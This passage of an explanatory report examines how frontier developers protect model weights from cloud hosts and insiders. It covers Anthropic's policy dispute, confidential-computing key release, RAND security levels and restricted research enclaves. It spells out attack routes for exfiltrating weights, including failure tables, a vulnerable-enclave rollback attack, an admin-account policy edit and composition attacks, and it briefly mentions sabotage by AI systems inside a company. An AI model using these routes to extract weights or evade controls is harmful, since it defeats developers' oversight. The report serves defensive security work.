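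RAND's scale ranks attackers mainly by resources, so it is awkward to apply to the companies that host a model and their staff. A data-center technician has almost no budget but has physical access to the server. A large cloud company has that same access and more money than any crime syndicate, yet the scale has no level specifically for such companies. Developers who adopt the scale still have to decide whether to count the companies that run their machines as attackers.

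### The dispute over Anthropic's policy

In 2025, there was a public argument about who could steal model weights. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties safeguards to the capabilities of the company's models. At the time, the policy's ASL-3 standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal the weights.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, which took effect on May 14, 2025, required ASL-3 security to stop attackers including criminal hackers, terrorist organizations, corporate espionage teams, internal employees, and state campaigns that used broad, untargeted techniques. The requirement excluded state programs that specifically targeted Anthropic, as well as about ten other groups with comparable resources.

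The new version also excluded "sophisticated insiders", defined as insiders who had continuing access to "systems that process model weights" or could request temporary access. Previously, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic called the change a minor revision to a footnote. Its reasoning, still in the policy's changelog, was that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards to make weapons. Anthropic thought they were more likely to do this through a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its restrictions, than by stealing the weights, which few employees could do anyway. The other danger it considered was sabotage by AI systems inside the company, which generally doesn't require anyone to steal weights.

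Eight days later, Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, with security measures aimed at "non-state threat actors". Critics said the timing looked as if Anthropic had lowered the standard in order to meet it. They also argued that the exclusion could cover a large share of technical staff, and that criminals often get in through an employee's account. If they are right, Anthropic could not easily keep its promise about organized crime while excluding the employees with the most access.

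#### Habryka's argument

In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, head of the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, applied the policy to Anthropic's cloud partners. He had sent Anthropic a version of the argument a month or two earlier, and he published it on the day Microsoft announced it would also host Claude.

Habryka's argument starts from Anthropic's promise to protect against corporate espionage teams. Claude's weights were on machines in many ordinary Amazon and Google data centers, and would soon be in Microsoft's too. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, a company team could reach the machines, for example by altering the access logs or by redirecting to another machine the network traffic that sets up a new copy of the model. Habryka thought it unlikely that Anthropic had its own cameras there or logs that the host could not falsify. Citing the confidential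 inference paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, he argued that a competent team with unlimited physical access could then extract the weights. Most of what that paper recommends was not standard practice in data centers. He concluded that Anthropic was probably violating its own policy.

Habryka did not think such a theft was likely. He put the chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable team at about 50%, and the chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6%. He also did not consider Anthropic's decision to use these hosts especially reckless. He objected that the promise does not mean what readers think it means, because it excludes some of the companies with the strongest motive to steal a rival's model.

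Others replied that the theft would be a serious crime and that the damage to a company such as Microsoft would far exceed any gain. Habryka pointed to Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests for what he considered a smaller gain. The objection concerns how likely a theft is, but Anthropic had promised protection against a type of attacker, whether or not that attacker was likely to try.

#### Anthropic's replies

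Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, answered that the company applied ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deployed models, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He would not discuss particular partners. Habryka asked whether this meant that none of the three hosts could extract the weights, even with an executive's support. According to Habryka, Clinton replied briefly that the May update on sophisticated insiders addressed this concern.

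Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, said the scenario was outside the policy's scope for the same reason. He and Habryka understood "insider" differently. Habryka took it to mean people who work for Anthropic, perhaps including contractors, and noted that the policy's own list used the words "internal employees". Karnofsky took it to mean anyone with authorized access, regardless of employer, and cited guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

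Suppose a manager at an Amazon data center can enter the room where Claude runs but isn't authorized to handle its weights. Habryka reads Anthropic's promise as treating the manager as an outsider and covering a theft organized by Amazon. The footnote's literal wording could make the manager a sophisticated insider, because the manager has access to systems that process weights. Habryka estimated that the literal wording would put 2,000 to 3,000 people outside the promise, whereas he and others he had asked had expected 50 to 100.

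Karnofsky then narrowed his position. He said he had been thinking of people authorized to access the weights themselves, and that even after asking around he did not know why the policy referred to systems instead. He doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had such authorization. In a later reply, he said the attackers Anthropic had promised to stop included partner employees with physical access but no authorization. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, but he said that the judgment wasn't his to make and that he did not know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners.

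After this clarification, the promise again covered the Amazon manager, and the remaining question was whether people like the manager could get the weights out. One participant pointed to Nitro, Amazon's server design, which gives Amazon's staff no administrative access to customers' data. NCC Group had reviewed the design and found no gap in that claim. Habryka answered that someone with unlimited access to the hardware has other ways to get in.

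Habryka had the better argument about the wording. Anthropic had named corporate espionage without exempting its business partners, and Karnofsky's clarification weakened the claim that the May update excluded those partners. The alleged violation is harder to establish because it depends on what the hosts' machines could withstand in late 2025, and neither side published evidence about the servers that held Claude.

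### Anthropic's policy in late 2026

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect on July 8. The policy no longer contains the list of attackers that Habryka relied on. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures alone.

Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its own ASL-3 protections, but its recommendations for the industry go much further. It thinks developers would probably need security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" once AI could either replace scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons or automate the work of top research teams. In the second case, it also wants developers to make sure that malicious employees with the highest levels of access gain no significant ability to cause a catastrophe.

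Cloud hosts do not appear as a threat in either part. Under one of Anthropic's provisions, companies bound by a credible, industry-wide safety regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights. Google develops its own frontier models and also hosts Claude, so under such a regime Anthropic could exclude Google from the threats it considers, even though Google has a competitor's motive and a host's access.

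Anthropic now publishes its list of attackers in its risk reports, which come out every three to six months. In the February report, Anthropic still said its security protected against most non-state attackers, including corporate espionage, and against "unsophisticated insiders". Sophisticated insiders and states with new attack techniques remained out of scope. Karnofsky had said he would push for clearer wording, but Anthropic defined sophisticated insiders as it had in the 2025 footnote, so the manager's position is as ambiguous as before. Anthropic listed physical attacks and compromised cloud infrastructure among the routes it had analyzed, but it did not name the cloud companies as possible attackers.

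According to ai.rud.is, the August report kept the same scope. It acknowledged that Anthropic was adding computing capacity from providers whose security was unevenly developed. The risk there is that others might exploit a host's weak security, which is different from the risk that a host decides to steal the weights itself.

Anthropic's commitment has also become looser. In 2025 it had to meet the ASL-3 standard before it could deploy certain models. Under the current policy, it must follow the practices it describes in its risk reports or record and report noteworthy changes. Someone making Habryka's argument today could still call the description misleading, but would find it harder to show that Anthropic had broken a rule.

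### Other developers' frameworks

According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic believes no frontier developer can currently stop sophisticated insiders or states with new attack techniques. Other companies set their goals differently in their 2025 frameworks.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's scale and recommended about SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. RAND's scale includes insiders from SL3 upward, so the recommendations cover theft by staff well before models can fully automate AI research. Google owns most of the machines that run its models, so an outside host is less of a concern for it than for Anthropic.

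In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI set a single goal of preventing theft by a motivated non-state actor. Read literally, that phrase covers a rogue employee or a cloud company as well as a criminal gang, but it doesn't specify how much access xAI assumed the thief would have. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 mainly listed types of controls, such as layered defenses and strict access management, and did not rank attackers on a scale like RAND's.

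Amazon develops models and is also one of the hosts in Habryka's argument. In its 2025 framework, Amazon cited Nitro's isolation as a protection for the models it trains. It therefore relies on the same server design to keep its staff away from its own weights and to assure Anthropic that Amazon staff cannot reach Claude's.

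## Unlocking weights only on a verified machine

In the clinic example, the developer's key-release service gave the weight key only to a machine that had passed attestation. The method is much the same whether a cloud company or a customer owns the machines, since the owner controls everything outside the TEE.

### From encrypted file to running model

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a reference design that can use two keys. A weight key encrypts the weights, and a master key encrypts the weight key. The master key stays inside the key-release service.

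1. The developer encrypts the weights with the weight key, and the key-release service encrypts the weight key with the master key.
2. The host stores both ciphertexts. Ordinary cloud storage will do, because neither is readable without the master key.
3. The host starts a TEE from the software image that the developer approved. The program inside generates a temporary key pair and keeps the private key in protected memory.
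4. The program obtains an attestation from the hardware that covers both the measurement and the temporary public key. It sends this to the key-release service, along with the encrypted weight key.
5. The service checks the attestation against its policy. If the attestation passes, the service decrypts the weight key, encrypts it again with the temporary public key and sends it back.
6. The program recovers the weight key, decrypts the weights in protected memory and loads them onto the GPU.

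The host handles the weights encrypted under the weight key, and the weight key encrypted under either the master key or the temporary public key. It can't decrypt the weights because it has neither the master key nor the private key that matches the temporary public key. This assumes that the host doesn't control the key-release service, because whoever controls that service can release the key.

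The TEE has no network connection of its own, so the host relays its messages. The host can block them, which stops the model from running but doesn't reveal the weights.

The program in the TEE is a general-purpose loader that contains no secrets. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that anyone can reverse-engineer its image. One image can serve many models and may rarely need to change, which limits how many versions the policy has to allow.

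### What a missing check allows

Most of the failures below come from Pattern Labs and Anthropic's list of risks. The check on the GPU's mode is one of the tests in NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*.

| Step | Mistake | What a hostile host can do |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting the weights | The developer leaves a plaintext copy in the host's storage | Copy it and ignore the TEE |
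| Storing the ciphertext | Nobody restricts access to the encrypted file | Keep a copy until the key leaks or someone breaks the cipher |
| Starting the TEE | The service accepts a TEE in debug mode | Attach a debugger and read the weights |
| Sending the attestation | The service doesn't require a fresh nonce | Reuse an old attestation whose private key it once stole |
| Sending the attestation | The service accepts a public key that the attestation doesn't cover | Substitute its own public key and receive the weight key |
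| Checking the policy | The service verifies the signature incorrectly | Run a modified image that copies the weights out |
| Checking the policy | The policy ignores the GPU's state | Load the weights onto a GPU with confidential mode switched off |
| Returning the weight key | The program trusts replies from any server | Send malformed replies that exploit a bug in the program |
| Decrypting the weights | Nobody has audited the program | Exploit a flaw, or an open port, to get the weights out |

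Developers can easily forget to remove old software from the policy. Suppose a developer approves version 1 of its inference program, then discovers that a specially crafted message can take control of it, and moves every machine to version 2. If the developer adds version 2's measurement to the policy but leaves version 1's in place, the host can start version 1 again on a genuine machine. The service sends the weight key because the signature is valid, the nonce is fresh and the measurement is in the policy. The host can then exploit the flaw and copy the weights.

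Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack. To prevent it, the developer has to remove version 1 from the policy. Updating every machine is not enough, because the attacker chooses which version to start. Changing the weight key does not help if the service would also give the new key to version 1.

The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Confidential Workload Upgrade Governance* (2025), guidance from an industry group, recommends that the operator add the new measurements before the rollout, reverse the change if the rollout fails, and remove the old measurements once it succeeds. Both versions stay valid in the meantime because machines still running the old one would otherwise fail their checks. If the old version has a known flaw, the developer must therefore choose between some downtime and a period in which the flaw can still be exploited.

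By contrast, NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* advises operators to "preserve rollback values" when the image changes, so that they can return to the earlier version if the new one fails. This is safe if they keep the old values on file and approve them again when needed. If the values stay in the live policy, the old image can still get the key.

### NVIDIA's reference architecture

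Both appendices belong to NVIDIA's 2026 reference architecture for running proprietary models on machines that a customer controls. Its *Introduction* compares the design with two existing options: offering a model only through an API, which protects the weights but gives the developer the customer's data, and publishing the weights, which lets customers keep their data in-house but leaves the weights unprotected. NVIDIA says its design protects both the weights and the data.

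The developer builds the whole guest image, which is everything that runs inside the confidential virtual machine. According to NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, the image contains the inference server, the software that requests attestations and a few supporting components, and remote login is disabled. Whenever the developer changes the kernel, a driver or the server's configuration, someone has to approve the new measurement before the machine can get production keys.

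The key exchange follows the steps above. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the verifier issues a fresh nonce and checks evidence from the processor, the GPU and the guest image together. It rejects revoked certificates and unexpected firmware or software. The developer places its keys and policy in a key-management system on the customer's premises.

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* sets out what each party does and what the design keeps from it.

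| Party | Role | Not trusted with |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Encrypts the weights, builds the guest image and defines the key-release policy | The customer's infrastructure, stored data and operational logs |
| Customer | Decides what data may enter and what the service may log or keep | Unencrypted weights, keys and model internals |
| Operator of the machines | Runs the servers, firmware, network and storage | Unencrypted weights, keys and decrypted memory |
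| Supplier of the confidential-computing software | Provides the attestation and measurement tools | Production keys, unless it also runs the key-release service |
| Builder of the application | Writes the gateway and the user interface | Keys and unencrypted weights |
| Key-release authority | Maintains the expected measurements and enforces the policy | Administration of the host or the virtual machine, by default |
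| End user | Supplies prompts and files | Model internals and administrative control |

On premises, the customer is often also the operator, so one company may fill both roles.

NVIDIA says that people who run the host, storage, network or data center shouldn't be able to see the weights "through normal platform control". It says this protection doesn't cover a malicious guest image from the developer, vulnerable inference code, an application that logs prompts, a compromised attestation or key-release administrator, side channels or physical attack.

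These exclusions affect prompts and weights differently. A malicious guest image or a logging application mainly endangers the customer's prompts, since the developer has no need to steal its own model. NVIDIA suggests that customers with sensitive data may want a source review, an outside audit or a reproducible build, but the design requires none of them. A compromised key-release administrator mainly endangers the weights. Vulnerable code, side channels and physical attacks threaten both, but the exclusion of physical attacks matters more to the developer, because a customer might attack its own server to steal the developer's weights but has little reason to do so to read its own prompts.

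NVIDIA also expects the parties to try to break the arrangement before using it. They should change the guest image, the number of virtual processors or the GPU's mode, and confirm each time that the machine gets no key. They should also try to log in, attach a debugger or dump the virtual machine's memory. These tests would catch many of the errors in the first table, though not an unknown flaw in an approved program.

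NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes a working version in which software from the security company Fortanix checks the attestation and stores the keys. NVIDIA validated it on Dell servers with AMD processors and eight RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs, with about 760 GiB of GPU memory in total. The "multi-terabyte" weight files that Anthropic describes would need a bigger system. NVIDIA also lists gaps that operators must fill. For example, the standard packages for Ubuntu 24.04 lack full host support for both AMD's and Intel's confidential virtual machines, although later releases add it.

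### Closed models on customers' premises

Google already supplies Gemini for use outside its own data centers. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in August that the on-premises release used NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, with confidential computing on both CPUs and GPUs. Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* describes a version whose models run in confidential virtual machines on customers' own Google-certified hardware. When customers order this version, Google Cloud asks for the information it needs to set up remote attestation of those virtual machines.

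Cirrascale, a smaller cloud company, resells Gemini either connected to outside networks or cut off from them (air-gapped). Its chief executive, Dave Driggers, described the product in VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026). It runs on a Dell server with eight NVIDIA GPUs, which either Cirrascale or the customer owns. Driggers said the model exists only in volatile memory and disappears when the power goes off. If someone tampers with the confidential-computing protections, the machine shuts down, records a marker, and must go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. To get a new version of Gemini, the customer briefly connects the server over a private link or has it replaced.

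VentureBeat concluded that even someone who physically possesses the hardware cannot get at the weights. This is a stronger claim than NVIDIA makes, since NVIDIA's design does not cover physical attacks. The claim appears to rest on the tamper response, and the article's only evidence for that is the word of an executive who sells the product. The article also doesn't explain how an air-gapped server gets the model back after a power cut. The server could keep an encrypted copy on disk, but then the weights would not be completely erased when it loses power.

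Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted uses similar hardware to protect prompts and replies, which Cohere promises to keep from its own staff and from the cloud company. Cohere lists the inference server, prompts and responses among the things the TEE protects, but not the weights. Cohere runs the service and the customer only sends requests to it, so Cohere doesn't need to hide the weights from a customer who administers the server.

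Red Hat and the open-source project around Tinfoil, a company that sells private AI services, are working on a system to protect both user prompts and model weights. They package the encrypted weights as a container image, the format companies already use to distribute cloud software, and release the key only to an attested TEE. In October 2025, Red Hat described this as exploratory work, not a supported product.

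| Offering | Owner of the machines | Weights hidden from | Prompts hidden from | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud | Customer or reseller | Customer and reseller | Google, because the data stays on the premises | Released in 2025; Cirrascale's version entered preview in April 2026 |
| NVIDIA's reference architecture | Customer | Customer and operator | Developer and operator | Blueprint with a validated implementation |
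| Cohere Model Vault Encrypted | Cloud company | Not a stated aim | Cohere and the cloud company | Commercial service |
| Red Hat and Tinfoil's design | Any host | Host | Host | Exploratory in October 2025 |

Gemini is the clearest case here of a leading closed model that customers can run on their own machines.

### Amazon's Nitro System

Amazon's service terms also guarantee that Nitro excludes Amazon's own operators, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic note. A developer can add a Nitro Enclave, a separate TEE that communicates only with the machine that started it, over a local channel. A proxy on that machine has a list of the outside services the enclave may reach, and an outdated or overly permissive list gives an attacker more ways in or out.

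A Nitro enclave gets its attestation from the hypervisor, which is also part of Amazon's system, while attestation on Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP depends on the chip maker's key. A developer on Nitro therefore relies on Amazon both to keep its own staff out and to report truthfully what is running. A developer who also uses Amazon's built-in key service relies on Amazon to release the key as well.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge that outsiders can't easily check a promise about operators' access, and they cite NCC Group's 2023 review as third-party verification. The review is good evidence that a single Amazon administrator couldn't log in and copy a model. It is weaker evidence that Amazon as a company couldn't copy one, because the company could change the design after the review or attack the hardware in its own buildings.

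Lugani and Narjala (2026), in *Verifiable, private AI*, announced that customers of Google Cloud's Confidential Space service can now have Intel do some of the work of verifying a machine before they release keys to it. The service also supports NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs. A developer that uses both no longer has to take Google's word for the state of the machine, though Google still physically controls it.

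### Links between GPUs, and other companies' chips

Blackwell encrypts the NVLink connections between GPUs, which Hopper leaves unencrypted. Verma and Drean (2026) explain in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* that Blackwell also treats the switch that joins the GPUs as untrusted, so the switch can no longer add up the GPUs' partial results. This improves security but slows some work.

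Published accounts disagree about whether the GPU's own memory is encrypted. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports that Blackwell encrypts it, whereas Verma and Drean, who measured Blackwell systems, say it stays unencrypted on both generations. The host's software cannot access the memory either way, but encryption could matter if someone attacks the chip physically.

A model that needs more than Blackwell's limit of eight confidential GPUs has to send data over a network. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a design for Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many machines, in which applications must set up their own secure channels. Asad and Grunseid expect fast transfers between machines to be harder under confidential computing, but did not measure them. NVIDIA's Rubin systems avoid part of the problem by extending protection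 to a whole rack.

None of this covers the chips that Google and Amazon design. Private AI Compute relies on Google's internal checks, which can protect Gemini's weights from a Google administrator. To keep its weights from Google, another developer renting TPUs would need a check that Google doesn't control.

On Amazon's Trainium chips, Nitro appears to provide the protection by isolating the whole virtual machine, rather than the chip providing it through attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give only NVIDIA's H100 as an example of a chip with its own protection. The same weights can therefore have quite different protection depending on which chips the developer's hosts use.

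### What the protection costs

The 1 to 3% loss that Asad and Grunseid report applies to carefully tuned software. Verma and Drean, who work at Tinfoil, measured about the same loss on one Blackwell GPU with software that NVIDIA had adapted, but much larger delays with an unadapted version of vLLM, a popular program.

| Measured by | Workload | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Tuned inference with a 229-billion-parameter model on four or eight B200 GPUs | 1.5% or about 3% of throughput |
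| Asad and Grunseid | Standard inference with an 8-billion-parameter model on one B200 | 34 to 39% of throughput |
| Verma and Drean | Kimi K2.6 on eight B300 GPUs with unadapted vLLM, 32 requests at once | 49% longer between tokens |
| Verma and Drean | The same system with one request | 118% longer between tokens |
| Asad and Grunseid | Training on eight B200s | 10 to 13% of throughput |
| Verma and Drean | Adapting Llama 3.3 70B on eight B300s | 21 to 30% of throughput |

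The arithmetic on the GPU costs almost nothing extra. The delay comes mostly from sending commands and data across encrypted links. Asad and Grunseid found that each command from the processor to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. Their test of vLLM sent about 185 commands for each step of text generation, so they could predict the delay:

185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds per step

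The measured delay was 2.28 milliseconds, added to a normal step of 4.51 milliseconds. Engineers can remove much of this delay by recording a long series of commands on the GPU and starting the series with a single command. In a simplified test, this technique reduced the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

Confidential mode also slows the loading of weights, a delay that hardly affects short prompts. Asad and Grunseid measured transfers from processor to GPU at 3.5 gigabytes a second in confidential mode, compared with 51.6 normally. One terabyte of weights would therefore take nearly five minutes to load over a single link instead of about 20 seconds, though several GPUs can load their shares in parallel. The delay occurs when a server loads a model, not with each request.

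Both groups sell confidential computing, as does NVIDIA, but an academic study supports their account of where the overhead arises. *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing in GPU-based Systems* (Yang, Sonji and Jog, 2025) found data transfers up to 19.7 times slower and commands up to 5.31 times slower. For a busy service with tuned software, the overhead is now too small to be a strong reason to leave weights unprotected from a host. It is still substantial for training and for a customer whose server handles only a few requests at a time.

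### Isolation from the host's software

The claim that a host's administrators cannot read prompts in a running TEE also applies to weights, under the same assumptions about the hardware and the approved program. Cohere lists side channels and deep physical access as remaining risks for prompts, and NVIDIA treats both as out of scope for weights.

A user's device can check a server again before sending another prompt, and refuse if the software has since turned out to be flawed, but the key-release service normally decides only once, when the machine starts. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup, and its acceptance test for a disabled key checks that the model fails to start. If a developer discovers a flaw later, it can withhold the key from new machines, but machines already running still have the weights in memory.

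## Keeping weights from the developer's own staff

Encryption keeps weights from a host because the host has no say in who gets the key, but the developer's employees do have a say. They write the key-release policy, and they build and approve the software it accepts. Some of them also handled the weights before encryption. In its reference architecture for customers' premises, NVIDIA promises that the developer "retains exclusive control" of the weights, but a company exercises that control through its staff, whom an attacker can bribe, threaten or trick.

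Even if a host cannot get past the TEE, an employee of the developer with any one of the following permissions could steal the weights.

| What the employee may do | How the employee could steal the weights | Why attestation doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the key-release policy | Add a rule that lets the employee's own account use the key | The key-release service follows the new rule |
| Approve new software for the TEE | Approve a program that copies the weights out | The measurement matches an approved value |
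| Control the build | Add copying code after reviewers have read the source | The developer unknowingly approves the altered program's measurement |
| Work with the weights before encryption | Copy the file | The thief never goes near the TEE |

Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the build environment "an extremely fruitful target" because a change there puts malicious code alongside the decrypted weights. They cite a 2016 conference talk about SGX, an Intel technology for protecting individual programs. The speakers showed that developers were downloading build tools over an unencrypted connection, so someone on the network could have swapped in malware. Reproducible builds, which let several parties build the program and compare results, make such tampering easier to detect.

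Systems that protect prompts have an advantage over those that protect weights, because the user's own device can check the server. With weights, the developer writes the access rule and also employs the people the rule should keep out.

### One stolen administrator account

In an example from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, a developer keeps its encrypted weights in Amazon's cloud storage and its master key in Amazon's key management service, both under the developer's own account. The policy lets only an attested TEE use the key. An attacker then takes over the account's administrator login.

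1. The attacker searches the account's storage and finds the encrypted weights.
2. The attacker looks up which master key protects them.
3. The attacker edits that key's policy so that the stolen account may decrypt with it.
4. The attacker has the service decrypt the weight key, and uses the weight key to decrypt the weights.

All the cryptography works as intended, but after the third step the policy no longer requires a TEE, so the attacker doesn't have to defeat one.

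The real administrator could take the same steps without stealing a login. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that anyone allowed to edit the policy "can technically decrypt" the model. They say an attacker could get this power by recruiting an insider, phishing, hacking a workstation or using a leaked access token. The developer can't abolish the right to edit, because someone has to remove old software from the policy when a flaw is found. But it can give the right to very few people and require two of them to approve each change.

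The paper also recommends logging every use of the key. The logs may identify a thief, but only after the weights have been stolen. For especially risky models, it suggests keeping the key-release service offline until a server needs to load the weights. This gives a thief fewer chances, but it suits a model that runs on a few closely controlled servers better than one whose servers start and stop all day.

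Emergency access can defeat these protections. Experts told RAND (2024) that even well-defended organizations may give certain people, such as operations or legal staff, "break glass" access, which can include every relevant encryption key. RAND was particularly worried about this access because it bypasses many other defenses and because some departments that have it lack technical skill and are easier to attack.

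### Where the key-release service runs

Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places for the key-release service. The choice determines who can still get the key.

| Location | Who can still obtain or use the key | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The host's cloud, under the developer's account | The host, the developer's cloud administrators, and anyone who takes over either | The developer has to trust the host's software and staff |
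| A machine that belongs to the developer | Developer staff who administer the machine or its software | The developer has to store keys, check attestations and secure the network connection correctly |
| Inside the TEE | Nobody by editing an outside policy, but anyone who can get a leaking program approved or exploit the approved one | Some TEEs have nowhere to store the key permanently |

The host's cloud is the most convenient location for the key service, because the cloud company's key service may already be able to check the company's own TEEs. It is also the least secure location, because the host has physical and network access to the key service and could bypass the policy.

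Once the service moves to the developer's own machine, a thief who has only the cloud account from the example can't edit the policy. But an administrator of the new machine could change the program that checks attestations so that it skips the check. The paper's claim that the move "eliminates the risk of policy edits by a threat actor" is therefore too strong when applied to the developer's employees. The move shuts out the host, but among employees it mostly changes which ones the developer has to trust.

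The program inside the TEE generates the key and never releases it, so no administrator ever holds it. This is harder to engineer because some confidential virtual machines have no persistent storage and no way to regenerate the same secret after a restart. The developer can instead keep one TEE running continuously and store the key in its encrypted memory, but the key is lost if that machine fails.

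When the developer upgrades the program, either the old TEE has to pass the key to the new one or the developer has to encrypt the weights again from another copy. In the first case, whoever decides which new programs may receive the key has much the same power as the policy editor in the Amazon example. In the second, the other copy needs protection too. Keeping the key inside the TEE therefore removes the easiest route for an insider at the developer, but control over new software remains as important as before.

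### RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5

RAND's 2024 report strongly recommends confidential computing, where available, for models that need SL4 or SL5. Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarize three conditions that RAND attaches. The two sources are not fully independent because Dan Lahav, who runs Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), co-wrote the RAND report.

The TEE has to withstand physical attacks by the developer's technicians as well as the host's. NVIDIA's current designs leave such attacks out of scope.

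The TEE has to generate and store the key that encrypts the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that this effectively requires a key-release service inside the TEE. For SL5, RAND adds an "irrecoverable key policy", under which no alternative route to the key exists. This rules out break-glass access, and if the key is lost, every copy of the weights that depends on it becomes unrecoverable.

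**Fixed and inspected code.** The developer has to specify the program in advance, have it audited, and sign it. The audit must confirm that the program doesn't leak the weights and uses them directly only where the AI workload needs them. This protects the weights from the developer's own staff only if the programmer who writes the code cannot also audit and sign it.

At SL4, RAND recommends combining TEEs with an advanced insider-threat program, occasional tests of employees' integrity, and staged attempts, both manual and automated, to steal the weights. The organization should also have four independent layers of security. SL5 raises that to eight and adds routine device inspections and supervised access for everyone.

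At SL5, copies of the weights that are not serving users are kept on a network with no connection to the outside world. Strict rules should prevent even people with approved access from taking large amounts of data out of the room. RAND makes an exception for production copies and says that supporting them at this level needs more research. It recommends developing a device similar to a hardware security module, which uses a secret key internally without revealing it, but specialized for running AI models.

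The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should be authorized to access the weights. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the number fell sharply, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND suggests resolving this with better interfaces, because most work with a model doesn't require reading all of its weights. A developer could then let hundreds of people use a model while very few could copy it.

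### Weights fresh from training

These protections begin once the weights are encrypted, but training produces unencrypted weights unless it also runs in a TEE. By the time the developer prepares a model for its inference servers, staff may have been working with plaintext copies for months. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, said that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though this will probably become less common.

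Pattern Labs and Anthropic offer two ways to close this gap for SL4 and SL5 models. The developer can harden the servers that train the model and prepare it for release, then encrypt the weights and destroy the unencrypted version. Or it can train the model inside a TEE and encrypt the finished weights there, so that no plaintext copy ever exists outside it.

The paper describes protecting weights at this stage as crucial but "beyond the scope of the confidential inference system". It also excludes the design principles for training in a TEE, along with fine-tuning and interpretability research, which studies how a model works internally. A developer could therefore follow the paper exactly and still have an employee steal the weights before the paper's protections apply.

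Hardened training followed by destruction is the easier option, and the paper calls it "best-effort". The developer has to find and destroy all copies of the weights, including intermediate versions saved during training. An employee who secretly made a copy during the run would still have it after the known copies were deleted.

Training inside a TEE directly addresses staff access to the weights, but it is much harder at the scale of a leading model. RAND cited an estimate that GPT-4's training took thousands of GPU-years, so eight GPUs of that era would have needed centuries. Confidential mode covers only eight Blackwell GPUs or one Rubin rack at a time, so a large training run would need many protected groups with secure connections among them, and it would run more slowly.

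### What researchers would have to give up

A developer that kept its staff from reading the weights would still need to test, change and study the model. These activities require different kinds of access.

Evaluation is the easiest work to do without direct access to the weights. Most tests send prompts to a model and score the replies, so evaluators could use a locked inference server much as customers do. They would need more access if they also wanted to retrain the model to test what an attacker could make it do.

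Fine-tuning changes a trained model's weights by training it on additional data. The TEE would have to load the old weights, run the training program and encrypt the new weights before storing them. Researchers could supply the data and look at the resulting scores without seeing either version of the weights. However, the training program has direct access to the weights, so the developer would have to inspect it as carefully as the inference program.

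Interpretability research is the hardest work to reconcile with keeping weights from staff. Researchers examine values inside a running model, often by writing a short program, looking at the result and changing the program a few minutes later. A tool that let them read any internal value could also let them read the weights.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed answer. It is a preliminary draft written for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The acknowledgments include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, including Jason Clinton, who replied to Habryka, but according to the draft, contributors don't necessarily endorse it.

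The draft puts all work that needs direct access to the weights, including training, fine-tuning and interpretability, inside "Weight Enclaves". A Weight Enclave is a set of machines in one building, isolated within a larger network that has no outside connection. Only authorized code may run there, and the developer must test and sign it first. Interactive coding is prohibited, so an interpretability researcher would have to submit each new program for approval instead of trying ideas directly on the model.

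Other experiments can run on the larger network, where the rules are looser. Thiergart and colleagues expect AI models to do much of the research. A model inside a Weight Enclave could propose an experiment, which would run in a confined environment outside the enclave, without access to the protected weights. This keeps ordinary research fairly fast, but the stricter rules would still slow researchers who need to look inside the most capable models.

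Enclaves in different buildings may not connect to each other directly. Outgoing data is also limited, and anything over the limits has to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that these restrictions may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. They speculate that the sites could be synchronized once a day by carrying storage devices between them.

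#### Approved pieces, unapproved result

Signing every program doesn't completely solve the problem, because a GPU workload consists of many small operations that may each be harmless on their own. Thiergart and colleagues warn of "composition attacks", in which someone combines authorized operations into a sequence that sends the weights out. An auditor who examined the operations one at a time would miss such an attack.

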